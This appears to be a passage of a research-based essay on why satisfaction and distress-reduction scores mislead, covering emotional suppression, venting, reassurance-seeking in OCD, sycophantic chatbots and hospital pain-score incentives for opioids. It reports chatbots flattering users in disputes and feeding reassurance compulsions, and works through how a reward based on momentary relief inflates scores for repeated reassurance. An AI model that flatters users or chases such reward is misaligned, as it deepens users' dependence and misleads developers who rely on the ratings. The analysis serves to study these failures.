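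The type of task probably explains part of the conflict with Wegner's theory. In white bear experiments, people try to avoid a thought continuously. Many newer experiments use the think/no-think task, in which people practise stopping a particular thought each time they see a reminder of it. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* describes one such experiment, in which people suppressed feared events they had imagined, and afterwards remembered them less well and felt less anxious about them.

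These results are promising, though the mental health outcomes are self-reported and 120 people is a small sample for judging who benefits. Participants also practised the training deliberately, so the results don't justify a chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions a fear. But they mean that a person who stops mentioning a fear may really be less afraid.

### What a calm face or message can mean

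Hiding an expression can reduce negative feelings a little, at least in some settings and for a short time, so the finding that suppression has no effect on them holds only in a weaker form. Expression still usually falls much more than feeling does, and a reward based on expression is the same whether the feeling was reduced or only hidden.

Suppose the woman's distress is 8 out of 10 and she begins to hide 4 points of it. If the effort of hiding also lowers her felt distress to 7.5, she will report 3.5. A system rewarded for the fall in her reported distress gets 4.5, of which only 0.5 reflects relief. Masking therefore has some real benefit in this example, in line with the results of Jones and colleagues, but the reward is still nine times too high.

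Typing may widen the gap between what people feel and what they show. These experiments mostly dealt with faces and bodies, which take some effort to control. A chatbot user can cry at her keyboard and still write that she is fine, or leave out how bad she feels. So she may get less of any benefit that comes from concentrating on her expression.

Asking about feelings separately can reveal feelings that people hide. In the 1998 experiment, students hid their disgust from an imagined observer but still reported it on a form, because the instruction to hide applied only to how they behaved during the film. A private question might also reveal what a chatbot user feels, provided she doesn't think the chatbot will react to her answer.

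Even an honest report of feeling better doesn't show that the cause of the distress has gone. Gross warns that reappraisal can lead people to overlook hazards at work or signs that a partner is abusive. They then feel better but lose the impulse to leave. Hiding a feeling can also keep its cause in place. He points out that people who see they have made someone angry can apologise, but if that person hides the anger, they may carry on as before. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a user bad advice may carry on if the user stops telling it that the advice made things worse.

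## Venting and dwelling on problems together

People who are upset often talk about it. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, cite research in which people talked to someone about 80–95% of the emotional events in their lives, typically several times and with several people. Large majorities in a European and an Asian sample believed that talking makes the feeling go away. If this belief is wrong, a person can express her distress, feel helped and rate the conversation highly while the distress stays much the same.

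### The catharsis hypothesis

The catharsis hypothesis holds that expressing a bad feeling gets rid of it. Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, traces the modern idea to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud. They argued in the 1890s that treating hysteria (then a diagnosis that covered nervous outbursts) required discharging the emotion left over from a trauma. If the trauma was an insult, they thought revenge might discharge that emotion. Later versions compared anger to pressure in a closed hydraulic system and held that people should release their anger a little at a time before it explodes.

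In a 1959 experiment on venting, people who hammered nails for ten minutes after being insulted were more hostile towards the person who had insulted them than people who were insulted but did no hammering. A 1977 review by Geen and Quanty concluded that venting doesn't reduce aggression. It can calm the body, but only if people act directly against whoever provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Someone's heart rate might therefore fall even though they are no less likely to attack.

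Bushman made 600 students angry by returning their essays with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The comment supposedly came from another participant, who didn't exist. A third of the students then hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about this critic and looking at a photograph supposedly of them. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. The students rated their anger on a scale from 15 to 75, and Bushman measured their aggression by letting them blast the critic with loud noise.

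Students who had thought about the critic were the angriest, at 29.8 points, compared with 27.3 for those who had thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who had sat quietly. They were also more aggressive than the quiet group. Both differences from the quiet group were about 0.3 standard deviations, so if the scores are normally distributed, the average student who vented was angrier than roughly 62% of those who sat quietly. Bushman compares venting to putting out a fire with gasoline, which is a strong comparison for an effect of this size, but the effect is in the opposite direction from what the catharsis hypothesis predicts.

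Dwelling on the critic was probably more of a problem than hitting the bag. The students who thought about fitness hit the bag more often than those who thought about the critic (128 times on average, against 112), but they were not significantly angrier than the quiet group. However, no group dwelt on the critic while sitting still, so we can't tell from this experiment whether dwelling was enough on its own or only had an effect when combined with hitting.

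*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.82). Activities that increase arousal, such as running or hitting things, reduced them by an average of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. But jogging increased anger by 0.71, while ball sports reduced it by 0.36. Activities that increase arousal made students angrier and other people slightly less angry.

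The evidence for calming down is also weaker than it looks from the headline figure. When experimenters provoked people first, calming activities reduced anger and aggression by only 0.22, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The average effect was 0.68 when people rated themselves but only 0.10, and not significant, when parents, teachers or others rated them. Perhaps others can't see that someone feels calmer, or perhaps people who have just taken a relaxation course know which answers the organisers hope for.

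ScienceAlert's *Venting Doesn't Reduce Anger, But Something Else Does, Says Study* (2024) quotes Bushman saying that any good feeling from venting "actually reinforces aggression". The meta-analysis doesn't establish this, since it didn't test whether people who enjoyed venting became more aggressive than people who didn't. The exciting activities it covers are also physical, and none consists of talking a problem over with someone.

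### Comfort or a different view of the event

Studies have mostly found that people value talking about upsetting events even when it doesn't help them recover. Nils and Rimé describe research in which people were still as affected by upsetting events they had shared as by those they had kept secret. In other experiments, people who talked about an upsetting memory recovered no better than a comparison group but rated the conversation as more beneficial. But in two experiments, people who had talked about a distressing film reacted better to seeing it again two days later than people who had only watched it.

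Bernard Rimé explains the usual pattern by arguing that an emotion keeps returning as long as the person sees the event in the way that first produced it. Suppose the woman with the unpaid rent tells a friend that she is going to lose her home, and the friend says how awful that must be. Sharing her fear comforts her for a few hours, but she still expects to lose her home. On Rimé's account, she recovers only when she sees her situation differently. A friend might help her do that, and a payment plan would give her a good reason to.

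To test this, Nils and Rimé had 89 psychology students each bring along a friend, partner or sibling. The guests watched a short film with testimony from girls forced into prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for 5 to 10 minutes with the student who had brought them. All the students asked the same questions, but the researchers had randomly given them different instructions:

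- Comfort: they listened, sympathised and showed understanding, without giving opinions about the film.
- Reframing: they stayed emotionally neutral but argued that such images had done some good and that people are also capable of great kindness.
- Both: they sympathised and also reframed the film.
- Neither: they stayed neutral and gave no opinions.

Immediately after the conversation, the guests rated how upset the film made them. They rated this again two days later, after watching the film a second time. At the second visit they also rated whether the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. In the table, "felt benefit" is the average of these three ratings.

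| Measure | Comfort | Reframing | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset after the conversation (1–10) | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.50 | 6.65 |
| Upset two days later (1–10) | 7.15 | 5.30 | 6.09 | 7.02 |
| Loneliness after the conversation (20–100) | 31.5 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| Felt benefit, two days later (1–7) | 4.47 | 4.23 | 4.62 | 3.70 |

Guests whose listener reframed the film, with or without comfort, were 0.9 points less upset immediately afterwards and 1.4 points less upset two days later (about 0.6 standard deviations). Comfort made guests 0.8 points more upset at first and made no significant difference two days later. But comforted guests felt less lonely and closer to their listener right after the conversation, and they later rated its felt benefit slightly higher (4.5 compared with 4.0). Two of the three questions behind that rating were about gaining a new perspective and having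 weaker negative feelings, neither of which comfort had produced.

The result for felt benefit is less certain than the result for recovery. Comfort's advantage was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and reframing also raised felt benefit by about 0.3 points, though not significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people value comfort more than reframing. It better supports a more limited claim, that a sizeable difference in recovery hardly showed up in people's ratings of the conversation.

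Nils and Rimé also conclude that simply putting an emotion into words makes it temporarily worse. This goes beyond their data, because guests in all four groups talked about their feelings. A 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues did include a silent group. After watching a distressing film, people whose listener challenged their view of it recovered better than the silent group, but people who talked alone or to a supportive listener did not.

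As part of the reframing in the 2012 experiment, guests also heard that the livestock markets had closed and that some countries had tightened their laws against child abuse. Some of their relief may therefore have come from learning that somebody had dealt with the cause. A friend can't give the woman in arrears similar news until her landlord agrees to a plan. Guests may also have played down how upset they were because someone close to them had just insisted on the positives. They filled in their forms away from that person, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

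### Co-rumination

Amanda Rose, an American psychologist, introduced the term co-rumination for friends' habit of repeatedly discussing their problems and dwelling on the bad feelings. In 2007 she and two colleagues reported on 813 schoolchildren they had surveyed twice, six months apart. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start later had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among boys, co-rumination predicted closer friendships but not more symptoms.

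The researchers didn't assign these children to co-ruminate, so something the surveys didn't measure, such as bullying at school, could have caused both the co-rumination and the symptoms. Co-rumination and symptoms may also increase each other, since girls with more symptoms and closer friendships went on to co-ruminate more. The habit could then sustain itself, because a girl who feels worse has more to discuss and a close friend willing to discuss it.

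In the film experiment, comfort similarly brought people closer without helping them recover. If a girl rated her friend after each conversation they spent dwelling on problems, the ratings would probably be high and might well rise as the friendship deepened. Such conversations could be even easier to have with a chatbot, because it is available at any hour and doesn't get tired of the subject.

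### The case for expressing distress and being heard

Writing about distress has a better record than hitting things. In a method that the psychologist James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s, people write privately about their deepest thoughts and feelings about a painful experience, typically for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days. A comparison group writes about something neutral. Joshua Smyth's 1998 meta-analysis of 13 studies found an average benefit of 0.47 standard deviations. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 studies found a correlation of only 0.075, or about 0.15 standard deviations, so the benefit is probably real but small.

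People often feel worse immediately after this kind of writing, so a mood rating at the end of each session could make a mildly helpful exercise look harmful. Writing might work better than talking because, in the few comparisons of the two, people who talk tend to report facts and try to convince their listener, while people who write privately use more emotional words and confront themselves. Private writers also have no listener to agree with their first interpretation.

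People may need comfort first. Soon after an upsetting event, they mostly want support and are rarely ready to see the event differently, so Nils and Rimé suggest comforting at first and reframing later. Their experiment didn't test this order, because listeners who comforted and reframed did both in one short conversation. But comfort did no detectable lasting harm, and feeling less lonely is a benefit in itself, even if it fades within two days. Someone who feels brushed aside may also end the conversation before the listener can help.

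### Telling a chatbot about a conflict

People may get about as much comfort from confiding in what they think is a machine as from confiding in a person. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, people disclosed either feelings or facts to a partner they believed was a chatbot or a person. Disclosing feelings had equivalent effects whichever they believed the partner to be. The experiment didn't use a real chatbot, so it tested the effect of people's beliefs and provides little evidence about how actual chatbots reply.

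Chatbots often take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

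The table shows how the approving version differed from the disapproving one in the third experiment, in points on a 1-to-7 scale. The last two rows come from a 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one had been in the right | +1.03 | +0.81 to +1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
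| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | +0.27 to +0.66 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +0.61 | +0.33 to +0.88 |

Willingness to repair combines three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing oneself. It was about 10% lower with the approving version in the live conversations, and 21–28% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes. Training on the quality ratings would favour the approving version, and the developer could not tell from those ratings that users had become less willing to apologise.

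Users couldn't easily correct for the bias themselves. They described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. In the imagined disputes, whether people thought the reply came from an AI or another person also made no significant difference. Users may have been less willing to repair partly because the approving chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In Rimé's terms, it left the user's first view of the event in place and added a second opinion supporting it.

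A serious weakness of the comparison is that the disapproving chatbot wasn't balanced. It had instructions to treat everyone's actions as unacceptable, even those of people who had behaved well. Part of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from users it talked into feeling guilty. People might also have rated a chatbot that weighed both sides nearly as highly as the flattering one. A third version with no fixed verdict could have tested both possibilities.

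Being less willing to repair a relationship is sometimes reasonable. A woman whose partner is abusive, for example, has good reason not to apologise or change herself to keep the peace. The Reddit community had judged only the imagined disputes, and nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the disputes discussed in the live conversations. The experiments also measured intentions rather than actual apologies. They didn't measure distress, so they can't show whether approval made anyone feel better or worse.

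A chatbot can offer comfort without expressing approval. The comforting listeners in the film experiment sympathised without giving their opinions. A chatbot could similarly tell a man who has fallen out with his brother that the quarrel sounds painful, without saying who caused it.

### What a satisfaction score captures

A satisfaction score for a supportive conversation mostly measures whether the person felt comforted, understood and close to the listener. It can miss whether the event she talked about still hurts when she is reminded of it, whether she now sees it differently and whether she is ready to mend a relationship. It is also a poor guide to the effects of repeated conversations, since someone can value each one while becoming more depressed over months.

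The film experiment shows how this could mislead a developer. Of the four groups, people who received comfort with reframing felt they benefited most, so ranking that approach first is reasonable. But people who received comfort alone felt the second most benefit, and they were the most upset two days later. Distress immediately after the conversation would have been a better guide, because it puts the four groups in the same order as distress two days later. The exact order is uncertain because each group had only about 20 people. The distress ratings were also useful partly because nobody was rewarding the listeners for lowering them.

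## Reassurance that brings people back for more

People who talk over an upsetting event mostly want understanding, but someone who asks whether a mole looks like cancer wants an answer. For most people, a good answer ends the matter. Others feel better for an hour and then ask again. Reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking to hear that something feared isn't true, usually for brief relief. These people's distress actually falls after each answer, rather than being masked, so an accurate measure taken at that moment will show the drop.

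Seeking reassurance is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have obsessions (unwanted thoughts, urges or images that keep intruding) and perform compulsions to reduce the distress. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) reports that the disorder affects 2.3% of people in the United States at some point in their lives. *Untouched*, an article on touch in OCD, cites a 2012 study in which nearly half of people with the disorder sought reassurance from someone, mostly about harm they believed they had caused or would cause.

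### From doubt to relief and back

Suppose a man with health anxiety, an excessive fear of being ill, notices a mole on his arm and thinks it might be cancer. He asks his wife, who looks at it and says it's fine, and his anxiety drops within seconds. An hour later he wonders whether the light was good enough for her to see it properly. His urge to ask is now stronger than before, because he has learned that asking relieves his anxiety.

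Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal and doesn't mean the action is harmful. Relief from a headache reinforces taking a painkiller in the same way.

In exposure and response prevention (ERP), the standard psychological treatment, the patient faces the trigger without performing the compulsion. The man would look at the mole and not ask anyone about it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes the current theory of why this helps. Exposure builds a link that competes with the old one between the mole and danger, but doesn't erase the old one. To build the new link, the patient has to expect one thing and experience another.

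He might expect to lie awake all night unless someone checks the mole. If he waits and is asleep by midnight, his prediction was wrong. But if his wife reassures him at nine, he never tests it, and he may believe that only her answer got him through the evening. By waiting, he can learn that he can bear not knowing, though this can't prove that the mole is harmless.

### How long relief lasts, and what happens when families stop

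Lucock and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, followed patients whose doctor had examined their stomach and told them that nothing serious was wrong. Their worry fell immediately, and those with moderate health anxiety mostly kept the benefit. In patients with high health anxiety, worry had risen again by the next day and was still raised a year later, so a measurement taken in the consulting room would have missed the relapse. The study had no group that went without reassurance, so it can't show that reassurance made anyone worse.

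A second opinion doesn't necessarily end the search for reassurance either. In interviews described in *Illness anxiety disorder*, ten people with severe health anxiety said they might see another doctor if their symptoms persisted after earlier doctors had reassured them. They wanted certainty, which doctors can rarely give.

Clinicians call it accommodation when relatives take part in a patient's rituals, for instance by answering the same question every night. Zaboski and colleagues report that when relatives do this, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since people with worse symptoms also ask their relatives for more accommodation.

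A randomised trial, *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz et al., 2020), gives better evidence. The researchers assigned 124 children with anxiety disorders either to have therapy themselves or to have only their parents see a therapist. The parents learned to cut back on accommodation while acknowledging the child's fear and expressing confidence that the child could cope. Their children improved about as much as those who had therapy themselves. The trial covered anxiety disorders, not OCD specifically. It also tested reduced accommodation together with support, so it doesn't show what happens when a family refuses to answer without offering that support.

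### Asking whether one is loved

In depression, the reassurance people seek is more often about their own worth. *Excessive reassurance-seeking and anxiety among Chinese new urban older adults* defines excessive reassurance-seeking as a fairly stable tendency to keep asking others whether one is valuable, even after they have repeatedly said yes.

The psychologist James Coyne proposed that a depressed person asks whether others really care, but suspects they reassure her out of pity, so she asks again. In his account, the others grow irritated and begin to withdraw, which seems to confirm her suspicion. For *Depression and the Response of Others* (1976), Coyne had students talk by telephone with depressed patients or with people who weren't depressed. Those who talked with depressed patients felt more depressed and hostile afterwards, and were less willing to have further contact.

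Thomas Joiner and two colleagues looked for the same pattern among student roommates in *When Depression Breeds Contempt* (1992). Roommates tended to reject mildly depressed men who sought a lot of reassurance and had low self-esteem, but the pattern did not appear among women. A meta-analysis by Starr and Davila (2008) found a correlation of 0.32 between reassurance-seeking and depression, but only 0.14 between reassurance-seeking and rejection. The first part of Coyne's account therefore has more support than the second.

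A chatbot can't get fed up and leave, so it removes the risk of rejection from Coyne's cycle. Users can still suspect that its reassurance is insincere, and they have good reason to when the chatbot is sycophantic.

### Where clinicians draw the line

The man's first question about the mole is reasonable because the answer might give him something to act on, such as which changes need a doctor's attention. If he asks again the same evening, with the mole unchanged, he is no longer looking for information. His wife can offer ordinary comfort without giving a verdict on the mole, by saying that he seems frightened and sitting with him.

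Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the person knew when to stop using the chatbot. Someone planning exposure exercises stops when the plan is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The topic alone doesn't show which is happening, because a patient can also revise an exposure plan over and over until it feels "just right". They also ask whether the help leaves the feared doubt open, and whether the patient could eventually manage without it.

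In *ChatOCD*, a clinician writing for the American psychiatric provider Sheppard Pratt makes the same distinction with examples from home. Asking AI to compare pillows was using a tool, but obsessively tracking a child's sleep with AI and seeking reassurance about it was a compulsion.

### A source that doesn't tire

According to Zaboski and colleagues, the effect of reassurance depends on how quickly it arrives, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much effort it takes to get and how often one can get it. If a man worried about a mole asks his wife, she may hesitate, answer vaguely, or say at eleven at night that she has looked at it enough. A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, and he can rephrase his question until the reply fits his fear exactly. The researchers think a person who answered this way would do the same harm. They present all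 of this as a hypothesis, since no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens what people learn from exposure therapy.

The evidence so far is mostly individual cases and anecdotes. In *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, Armstrong (2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s, whom she calls Hailey, with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey began using ChatGPT for work emails on her boss's recommendation. Over two years, she came to ask it whether her messages sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest and whether she would get into graduate school. She used it several times a day during stressful periods, but could go days without it when life was calm.

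ChatGPT made her more confident at first, but over time she trusted her own judgment less. She knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told it not to sugarcoat its answers. She then needed reassurance about its reassurance, and asked, "Are you just saying that?" Asking for predictions about her applications made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. Armstrong used no standardised measures and does not claim that ChatGPT caused the decline.

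SODP, a learning collaborative on patients' use of AI, describes Ashton, a 17-year-old with OCD who feared skin cancer, which his father had been treated for. Ashton had once spent about three hours a day checking his skin, but he improved over his first year of ERP. Then he relapsed, and eventually told his psychologist that he had been secretly uploading photos of marks on his skin to an AI for two months. The AI's answers were measured and medically reasonable, but each brought only short relief. The document doesn't say whether Ashton is a real patient, so his case is best read as an illustration that the accuracy of each answer may not be the problem.

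Barkhuff analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI and OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. One person had stopped asking friends for reassurance and now asked ChatGPT instead, and wrote that the friends probably thought they were better. Another wrote that reassurance from AI always helped them out of a spiral. These are self-reports from people who chose to post, and Barkhuff coded the posts alone.

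Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used language models to classify 5,126 Reddit posts about AI and mental health. In about 390 of them (7.6%), the main purpose was seeking reassurance. These posts were more often negative about AI than posts about uses such as self-exploration or practical support, and their writers often described guilt or worsening symptoms. The sample may overrepresent bad experiences, because people who are happy with a reassuring answer have little reason to post about it.

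Anxiety may also lead to heavy chatbot use more than heavy use leads to anxiety. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study didn't look at reassurance-seeking separately, so it doesn't show what happens to someone like Ashton.

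### Ten successes in one evening

Suppose the man with the mole asks a chatbot about it ten times between seven and midnight, each time in a new conversation. He honestly rates his anxiety from 0 to 10 before and after each conversation, and the chatbot's reward is the drop in his rating.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
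| Anxiety after | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Scored by conversation, the evening was ten successes out of ten, with a total reward of 28. That is almost three times the length of the scale. His anxiety actually went from 6 to 5. The rest of the reward comes from the nine times it rose again by 3 points between conversations:

total reward = (first score − last score) + rises between conversations

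28 = (6 − 5) + 27

The numbers are invented, but the equation holds for any series of scores. Each time the doubt returns, the chatbot can earn more reward by bringing the anxiety down again. Measuring success by return visits would make the evening look even better.

Suppose a second chatbot answers the first question the same way, and his anxiety falls from 6 to 3. When he comes back with his anxiety at 6 again, it reminds him that he has already had an answer and suggests that he wait. He leaves annoyed, with his anxiety at 7. Over the next hour it falls to 3 without another answer, and he doesn't ask again. This chatbot has one success, one failure and a total reward of 3 − 1 = 2, because the later fall, from which he learned something, happened outside any conversation.

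Scoring the whole evening once, from the first report to the last, reverses the ranking. The first chatbot then earns 1 and the second earns 3.

### When the chatbot recognises the pattern

Some chatbots already do something like this, though not consistently. One post Barkhuff collected describes ChatGPT refusing to answer any more reassurance questions, while another says AI encouraged the writer's compulsions.

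Advising people to look for help elsewhere isn't always enough. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some users who consulted it compulsively, across 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Some avoided other sources of support even though Claude recommended them, and some kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. They asked about everything from medical and legal problems to whether to shower or eat first, so the finding isn't specific to reassurance-seeking.

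Patients can also instruct a chatbot to decline requests for reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues warn that current models follow such instructions imperfectly, that a distressed patient can open a new session without them, and that checking whether the block still works can itself become a compulsion. They prefer to start with the patient's behaviour, for example by allowing one question with no follow-ups or rephrasing. Later, they would have the patient make small decisions without the chatbot. Nobody has yet evaluated these strategies for chatbot use.

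Barkhuff proposes that chatbots stop answering repeated questions and pause conversations that have gone on for hours. A simple check for repeated questions might miss someone like Ashton, because new marks on his skin set off new rounds of checking. A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations could notice the tenth photograph in a week, but one of those marks might need a doctor. The chatbot could explain once which signs a doctor should see and then decline to judge further photographs.

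*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes tests for this problem. In one, a simulated user with OCD keeps asking for reassurance that feared outcomes won't happen, and the test checks whether the chatbot keeps giving it or gently limits it and encourages the user to tolerate uncertainty. In another, the user gradually comes to rely on the chatbot as the main way to calm down. Such tests can identify a chatbot that reinforces reassurance-seeking, but they can't show whether a real patient recovers after the chatbot stops doing so.

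A patient may also seek reassurance less openly. Zaboski and colleagues note that people with OCD often seek it covertly, and that they may turn to search engines, forums or relatives if a chatbot won't provide it. If the chatbot won't look at his mole, the man can ask what harmless moles look like in general. A developer who counted only direct requests would see them fall to zero even if he were still seeking reassurance in these other ways.

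## Pain scores, satisfaction surveys and opioids

An opioid can lower a patient's pain for several hours, much as a reassuring answer can lower a worried man's anxiety for an hour. The relief is real in both cases, but the harms come later, when nobody may be measuring them. American hospitals asked patients about their pain, published the answers and for some years received money based on them. Many doctors came to believe this pushed them to prescribe opioids, strong painkillers such as oxycodone that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Their belief changed national policy, although the evidence for it is mixed.

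### A fifth vital sign

Until the mid-1990s, American doctors largely reserved opioids for pain after surgery and in the last stages of cancer, as two Ohio physicians, Papp and Jerry, recall in *Patient satisfaction surveys need to better address pain management*. Critics thought this left many people in needless pain. Mitchell Max, then president of the American Pain Society, wrote in a 1990 editorial that doctors had not become better at assessing or treating pain, according to a column published by the American College of Surgeons (2019).

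In 1995 (some accounts say 1996) James Campbell, another president of the society, proposed that doctors and nurses treat pain as a fifth vital sign, alongside temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. The society argued that if staff assessed pain with the same zeal as the other signs, "it would have a much better chance of being treated properly" (quoted in ACP Hospitalist, 2014). Unlike a pulse, though, a pain score depends on what the patient says. According to *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, a comparison of public and private hospitals, clinicians were meant to accept the patient's report and act on it.

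The health system for US military veterans adopted the idea first. According to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*, it made pain a national priority in 1998 and from 1999 required staff to record a pain score from 0 to 10 at every clinical encounter. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued standards for assessing and treating pain. Baker, in *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*, defends them on the commission's behalf as a response to a national outcry about undertreatment. The standards required hospitals to have policies on pain and to train their staff, but did not require drugs. The commission offered the veterans' programme as an example of how to comply, then withdrew the example in 2002. In 2009 it stopped requiring hospitals to assess every patient's pain, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission debunks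 5 misconceptions surrounding pain management standards*.

Recording a pain score did not necessarily improve care. Researchers compared the records of 300 visits to one veterans' clinic before the scoring rule with 300 visits after it, and found no significant change on any of seven indicators of good pain care. Doctors started a new painkiller at 8.7% of visits before the rule and 11.0% after it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −2.5 to +7 percentage points, so a sizeable increase is possible. But even after the rule, 52% of the 79 patients who rated their pain at 4 or higher got no new treatment for it at that visit, and the records for 22% showed no attention to the pain.

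### How a patient's answer became money

A pain score in a chart gives a busy doctor little reason to act, but hospitals had a stronger reason to act on pain because of a national survey, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). The survey goes to a random sample of patients between 48 hours and six weeks after they leave hospital. It belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS began publishing each hospital's pain results in 2008 and tied HCAHPS scores to payment in 2012.

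Patients who had needed medicine for pain also reported how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it, choosing from "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "always". Papp and Jerry point out that only "always" counted in the payment formula. A hospital could improve its score by moving a fairly comfortable patient from "usually" to "always", but not by moving a patient in severe pain from "never" to "usually". The formula therefore gave hospitals no extra reason to focus on the people in the worst pain.

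The sums were small. CMS at first withheld 1% of hospitals' payments, which they could earn back through good results, according to *Is higher patient satisfaction associated with better stroke outcomes*. For a hospital due $100 million, that is $1 million. Pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of the survey score, so even if the survey alone had decided the whole amount, the part at stake for pain would have been

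$1,000,000 × 1/8 = $125,000,

or 0.125% of the payments. The true share was lower, because the formula also included other measures of quality. In CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (2016), a transcript of officials answering questions from hospital staff, the agency calls the effect of the pain questions on payment negligible.

Doctors may still have felt strong pressure, because some hospitals used the results to judge individual doctors. CMS warned them not to. The survey asks about the whole stay, during which a patient may see many doctors, and few hospitals collect enough answers to compare one doctor with another. But a doctor whose manager shows her a poor score has reason to worry about it, even if the hospital stands to lose little money.

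Some doctors also overestimated the stakes. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* thought a hospital "does not get paid" if an audit finds it controlled pain badly. Papp and Jerry report a survey of 1,100 Ohio physicians, 74% of whom felt increased pressure to prescribe opioids because of the pain questions. This is good evidence that many doctors felt pressured, but it doesn't show how many prescriptions they wrote as a result. Doctors who had prescribed too freely might also have preferred to blame the pain questions rather than their own judgment.

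### Why prescribing looked like the quick route

Papp and Jerry call freer use of opioids the simplest way for doctors to improve their scores. A doctor can write a prescription in a minute, while physical therapy takes staff time. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had offered ice packs or a more comfortable position. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *SHM submits comments to CMS on OPPS proposed rule* objects to the word "everything" in the second question, since opioids are part of everything a doctor could do. ECRI (2017), a patient safety organisation, notes that patients may fill in the survey while they still have opioids from the hospital, so a generous prescription at discharge might earn a better answer.

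CMS replied that patients expect relief rather than a particular drug, and that neither question mentions opioids. That is a fair defence of the wording, but it doesn't remove the incentive, because a score that any treatment can raise still favours the fastest one, and the form had no question about addiction, overdose or whether the patient was still taking the pills three months later.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which patients stayed satisfied without getting the treatment they had asked for if the doctor dealt with their concerns. But such conversations take longer. The paper also cites evidence that doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order optional services, such as advanced scans for new back pain.

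### Did prescribing raise the scores?

The incentive could do harm even if opioids had no effect on scores, as long as doctors believed they did. Most of the research tests whether opioids affect scores, not whether doctors believe they do.

The best-known study covers 31,481 surgical patients at 47 hospitals in Michigan between 2012 and 2014. According to The Hospitalist, the surgeon Jay Lee and his colleagues divided the hospitals into five groups by how much opioid medicine their patients obtained after surgery. Patients in the lowest group averaged less than 356 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent in the 30 days after discharge (about 47 standard 5-milligram oxycodone tablets), and those in the highest averaged more than 465 milligrams (about 62 tablets). HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* gives pain scores of 69.5 for the lowest group and 69.1 for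 the highest.

This is evidence that a hospital can prescribe less without lowering its scores, at least within the range of ordinary practice, but it's weaker evidence that opioids never raise a score. Hospitals whose patients have more painful operations may both prescribe more and get worse survey scores, which could hide a benefit from opioids. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only with hospital averages. They also counted pills patients obtained after discharge, while the survey asks about pain during the stay.

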